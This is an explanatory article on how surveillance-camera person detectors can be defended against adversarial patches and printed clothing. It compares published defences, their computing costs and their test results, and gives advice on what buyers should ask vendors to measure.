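Both methods failed almost completely against patterned clothing. The network may not recognise a whole garment as a patch. Even if it does, blacking out a coat and trousers leaves only a head, hands and shoes for the detector to find. The results don't show which problem caused the failures.

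An intruder alarm could use the same patch-finding network to raise an alert without first repairing the picture, because a large suspicious area moving through an empty yard is reason enough to call a guard. This would require running an extra network on each frame, and posters, flags and ordinary boldly patterned shirts would cause false alerts. An attacker could also try to design a pattern that evades both the detector and the patch finder.

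### Looking for objects the detector can't explain

DetectorGuard, from 2021, leaves the picture unchanged and adds a second model. The main detector draws its boxes, while the second model marks parts of the picture that seem to contain an object. If a group of marks lies outside every box, the system raises an alert, because something may have hidden an object from the detector.

The second model examines small regions separately and limits how much each can affect the result. A patch can therefore corrupt only a limited number of marks. This makes it possible to prove that some attacks will fail, whatever the patch looks like.

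Suppose a person normally produces 12 marks, and the system raises an alert when at least four lie outside a box. If a patch can affect no more than five marks, at least seven remain, so an attacker who removes the person's box still triggers the alert. If the patch can affect nine marks, only three are certain to remain, and an alert is no longer guaranteed.

The proof therefore covers a particular person in a particular picture, with one patch up to a size that the tester specifies. A patch on the body usually reaches more of the person's marks than one beside it, so the guarantee may hold for a patch beside the person but not for one on the body. A full garment can reach nearly all the marks, so it will usually fall outside the guarantee.

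The guarantee covers an alert but not a correct box around the person. An alert is enough for an intruder alarm. If the main detector finds someone whom the second model misses, the system keeps the box, so a weak second model doesn't cause extra misses. It can cause false alerts, though, whenever it marks a shadow or a bush that the main detector rightly ignores. An attacker could trigger such alerts deliberately by hanging up a pattern that the second model marks and the main detector ignores.

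### Searching many masked copies

ObjectSeeker, from 2023, makes many copies of a picture, covers a different part of each, and runs the detector on all of them. It draws lines across the picture and, for each line, covers one side in one copy and the other side in another. If a copy hides the whole adversarial patch but leaves enough of the person visible, the detector can find the person.

In this example, a picture is divided into ten columns, a person stands in columns 4 to 7, and the detector finds the person whenever at least half of the body is visible. The table shows the best copy for several patch positions, using only vertical lines.

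| Columns the patch covers | Columns hidden in the best copy | Body still visible | Guaranteed detection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 to 4 | Three quarters | Yes |
| 5 | 1 to 5 | Half | Yes |
| 6 | 6 to 10 | Half | Yes |
| 7 | 7 to 10 | Three quarters | Yes |
| 5 and 6 | 1 to 6, or 5 to 10 | One quarter | No |
| 4 to 7 | 1 to 7, or 4 to 10 | None | No |

The colours on the patch make no difference in the first four rows, because the useful copy doesn't contain them. A tester can check the guarantee by covering the same columns in a photograph of the person in plain clothes and running the detector. A patch one column wide fails anywhere on this body, but one twice as wide may succeed in the middle of the chest, where it would be on a shirt.

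The software doesn't need the patch's size or shape in advance, but a tester needs both to state a guarantee. The guarantee also assumes that one mask can hide the whole pattern. A matching shirt and rucksack may count as one large patch.

Masking part of an image along a horizontal line could help against a T-shirt with an adversarial pattern. A copy of the image that hides everything above the waist still shows the legs, and some detectors may recognise a person from legs alone. This would fail if the person also wore patterned trousers or a full-body garment, because any mask that covered the whole pattern would also cover nearly the whole person.

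A grid of ten columns and ten rows has 18 internal lines, which give 36 masked copies. Including the original frame, the detector runs 37 times. If one run takes 30 milliseconds, the search takes 1.1 seconds per frame. More copies also mean more chances of a false detection. If each run had an independent 0.1% chance of producing one, the chance per frame would rise from 0.1% to 3.6%. The real increase would probably be smaller because the copies resemble one another, and a system can filter the extra boxes.

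Li and colleagues left defences with proofs out of their comparison because, they said, these work only against very small changes and take too long to run. The examples they cite address faint changes, not patches. ObjectSeeker's proof covers patches of any colours, so only the running-time objection clearly applies to it.

### When the attacker knows the defence

A test that uses old patterns against a new defence shows only that the old patterns fail. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the defence works and designs a pattern to defeat the whole system. Against Segment and Complete, for instance, the attacker would try to lower the person score computed after the patch finder has run.

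Some defences make the attacker's calculation harder without making the model much safer. For example, a step that either covers a pixel or leaves it alone has no useful slope, so the attacker can't tell which small change would help. The attack then fails, and the defence appears stronger than it is. A capable attacker replaces that step with a smooth approximation during the calculation, then tests the finished pattern against the real defence.

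The proofs for DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker also cover adaptive attackers, because they hold for every pattern within the stated limits. PBCAT has no such proof, but it kept a useful part of its performance in digital tests against adaptive attacks. Segment and Complete kept some of its performance against patches but almost none against clothing.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a broader benchmark, examines eleven patch defences and considers adaptive attacks, but leaves attacks printed on clothes to future work. A high score on it would therefore be weak evidence that a defence can detect someone in a coat printed with an adversarial pattern.

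### What small devices can run

Adversarial training suits cheap cameras because the extra computation happens during training, and the finished model is no larger or slower than before. Costa and Pinto tested several kinds of defensive training on Visual Wake Words. The table shows accuracy for the rounded (quantized) version of the model that such a device would run. AutoAttack and C&W are strong digital attacks that alter the whole picture.

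| Training | No attack | AutoAttack | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.0% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Defensive distillation | 82.9% | 69.7% | 4.5% |
| Standard adversarial training | 78.5% | 81.4% | 42.6% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 74.8% | 2.3% | 0.5% |

Defensive distillation trains a model on the softened scores of another model, which makes the trained model less sensitive to small changes in its input. It did well against AutoAttack but failed against C&W, so a vendor could make it look effective or useless by reporting only one of these results. Ensemble training, which trains a model on attacked pictures taken from other models, reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by 16 points and gave no protection against either attack.

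Standard adversarial training was the most robust of the four. It scored slightly higher under AutoAttack than without an attack, presumably because the two tests used different samples of pictures. The attacker computed the changes on the retrained model before rounding, so the test did not just reuse old attacks. C&W still pushed accuracy below 71%, the minimum that Costa and Pinto set for a successful defence.

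The defence lowered accuracy without any attack by 12.5 points, which leaves the model below the benchmark's target of 80%. If the loss were the same for pictures with and without people, the camera with 980 empty clips and 20 visitors a week would produce about 122 more false alarms and miss two or three more visitors. Few owners would accept these extra errors to guard against an attack they may never face.

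Cleaning the picture before the model processes it reduces accuracy less but needs more computing. Costa and Pinto tested one method that reduces the number of colours and smooths the picture, and another that reconstructs it with a second network. The second network was too large for them to test on the person task. They also used attacks computed for the undefended models, so the tests were not adaptive. The methods worked well against small changes and worse against large ones, which is discouraging because a printed garment makes large changes.

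Masked copies are even less practical on a battery camera. If the model accounts for half of the device's energy use, running it 37 times instead of once raises total consumption 19-fold, so a battery that lasted a year would last less than three weeks. A motion sensor could instead wake a larger, better-defended model, without relying on a small model that an attacker could fool.

#### AdvScan

*AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) detects attacks from the power consumption of the chip that runs the model. The method relies on attacked pictures causing unusual activity in the network, which changes how much current the chip draws. It records the chip's power consumption for normal inputs of each class, then compares the consumption for each new input with the record for the class that the model predicted. A large difference triggers a warning.

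One method for detecting attacks was tested on models that recognised handwritten digits, ten kinds of everyday objects and animals, and spoken words, but not on person detectors. In 318,400 tests on two microcontrollers, it missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms. It added about 1.6 milliseconds to the running time of a model that took roughly one millisecond.

The assumed attacker feeds altered data into the device through software and has no physical access to it. A person in a printed coat is a different case, because the camera records a real scene. The method might still detect unusual activity, but the results don't show that it would. The "no person" class is also very broad, including snow, headlights and empty rooms, so normal power use may vary more for it than for pictures of the digit 6.

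In a limited adaptive test by Paul and Zuzak, an attacker who knew the warning threshold weakened the attack step by step until the warning stopped. By then, the attack no longer fooled the model in any reported trial. A stronger attacker would look for a change that fools the model while keeping power use normal. Heat and ageing can change a chip's power use, so an outdoor camera might need regular recalibration. Every model update also requires new reference measurements.

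### Measures outside the model

Dela Cruz and colleagues recommend several partial checks across the surveillance system instead of a single fix. They warn that many apparent improvements disappear when the camera, the distance or the form of the attack changes. Some of the most useful checks don't depend on the detector's person score.

#### Motion alerts

A motion alert responds to any change in the picture, so it can catch a person in a patterned coat or the Marines' cardboard box. But it also responds to the rain, cats and branches that owners bought person detection to ignore.

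In the earlier example, one camera records 1,000 clips a week, and the person detector reduces them to 46 alerts at a threshold of 0.5. If motion alone triggered an alert, the owner would have to check all 1,000 clips, which would take just over four hours at 15 seconds each. A site with 30 such cameras would need 125 hours of checking a week, or about three full-time guards.

The owner can reduce the number of clips by limiting motion alerts to night-time, to the area near the fence, or to large objects that move steadily towards a building. If those conditions remove 95% of the clips, 50 remain per camera. An intruder who crawls slowly might then avoid an alert, so tests of the rule should include crawling.

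#### Disagreement between sensors

Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest treating disagreement between visible and thermal cameras as a warning sign. This requires a second camera and aligning the two views. The cameras can also disagree when there is no attack, for example because of a warm engine or a person behind a window, which ordinary thermal cameras can't see through.

If two cameras each independently detect 90% of people in ordinary clothes, they will disagree on 18% of them. On a site where staff pass the cameras 200 times a night, that would produce about 36 disagreements. At a fence where nobody should be, there would be very few, and a guard could check them all. Saved clips of these disagreements would also give the manufacturer examples of people whom one detector missed.

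#### Human review

A guard who sees the picture is likely to notice a strange coat, but reviewing clips at random is an inefficient way to find a rare miss. If one of 30,000 clips that produced no alert shows an intruder, checking 1,000 at random takes more than four hours and has only about a 3% chance of finding it. Starting with clips whose person scores fell just below the threshold should improve the odds, unless the coat's pattern has lowered the score almost to zero. Sending a colleague to walk past the cameras at unannounced times takes less work and also shows whether the guards respond to the alert.

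#### Keeping the model secret

The tests on Visual Wake Words suggest that secrecy makes an attack harder, but it protects a camera less if anyone can buy one and test it at home.

Keeping the model secret also makes independent testing harder. A buyer can't commission a full adaptive test if the vendor refuses to give anyone access to the model. A laboratory that signs a confidentiality agreement could test the model without publishing its details.

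#### Retraining on known patterns

A manufacturer can add pictures of known adversarial patterns to the training data. This should help against somebody who buys a published design, but much less against a new one. AD-YOLO, which learns to recognise adversarial patches as a separate type of object, scored 39.0% in Li and colleagues' adaptive patch test, compared with 37.3% for the undefended detector. It scored about six points lower than the undefended detector on ordinary pedestrian photographs, but the two systems use different detectors, so the defence may not be the only cause.

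Designers can make retraining less useful by giving each garment a new pattern and keeping the strongest patterns unpublished, as noRecognition does. Adversarial training partly avoids this problem by computing new attacks throughout training. Either way, the manufacturer has to test the new model, deliver it securely to existing cameras, and check that it hasn't become worse at detecting people in plain clothes.

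### What a buyer should ask the vendor to measure

A site test should use the camera at its intended height and with its everyday settings, and it should cover more than clothing.

| What to measure | Conditions to specify |
|---|---|
| Share of complete approaches that raise an alarm in time | The real route, by day and at night, with the guards' response time |
| Effect of clothing on that share | Plain clothes, a random print, and a full garment designed against this model and its defence |
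| Effect of movement and simple disguises | Crawling, rolling, and walking under a box or behind branches |
| False alarms per camera per week | The same settings, including bad weather |
| Computing and energy cost | Frame rate, alert delay and battery life with the defence switched on |
| Change after an update | The same tests before and after the vendor installs a new model |

The recall and false-alarm figures must come from the same threshold. In the earlier example, one model had 95% recall at a threshold of 0.3 and only five false alarms at 0.8. A vendor could truthfully quote both numbers, even though no single threshold achieves both.

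To show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than 5% of people in a certain kind of clothing, testers need 59 independent approaches with no misses. For a limit of 1%, they need 299. At two minutes per approach, the first test takes about two hours and the second about ten. The testers should vary the people, the weather and the route.

Passing MLPerf Tiny, the public benchmark for small devices, doesn't show whether a system resists evasion, because the benchmark's accuracy requirement doesn't include any attacks. NIST's 2025 report describes attacks and ways to reduce the risk, but it is guidance and doesn't certify products.

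The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to make a model fail. The act sets no maximum miss rate for people in patterned clothing, and software that only detects people may not count as high-risk. A buyer who is offered a certificate should therefore ask for the test protocol and check whether the tests included people trying to avoid detection. If they did not, the buyer can make such a test a condition of the contract.
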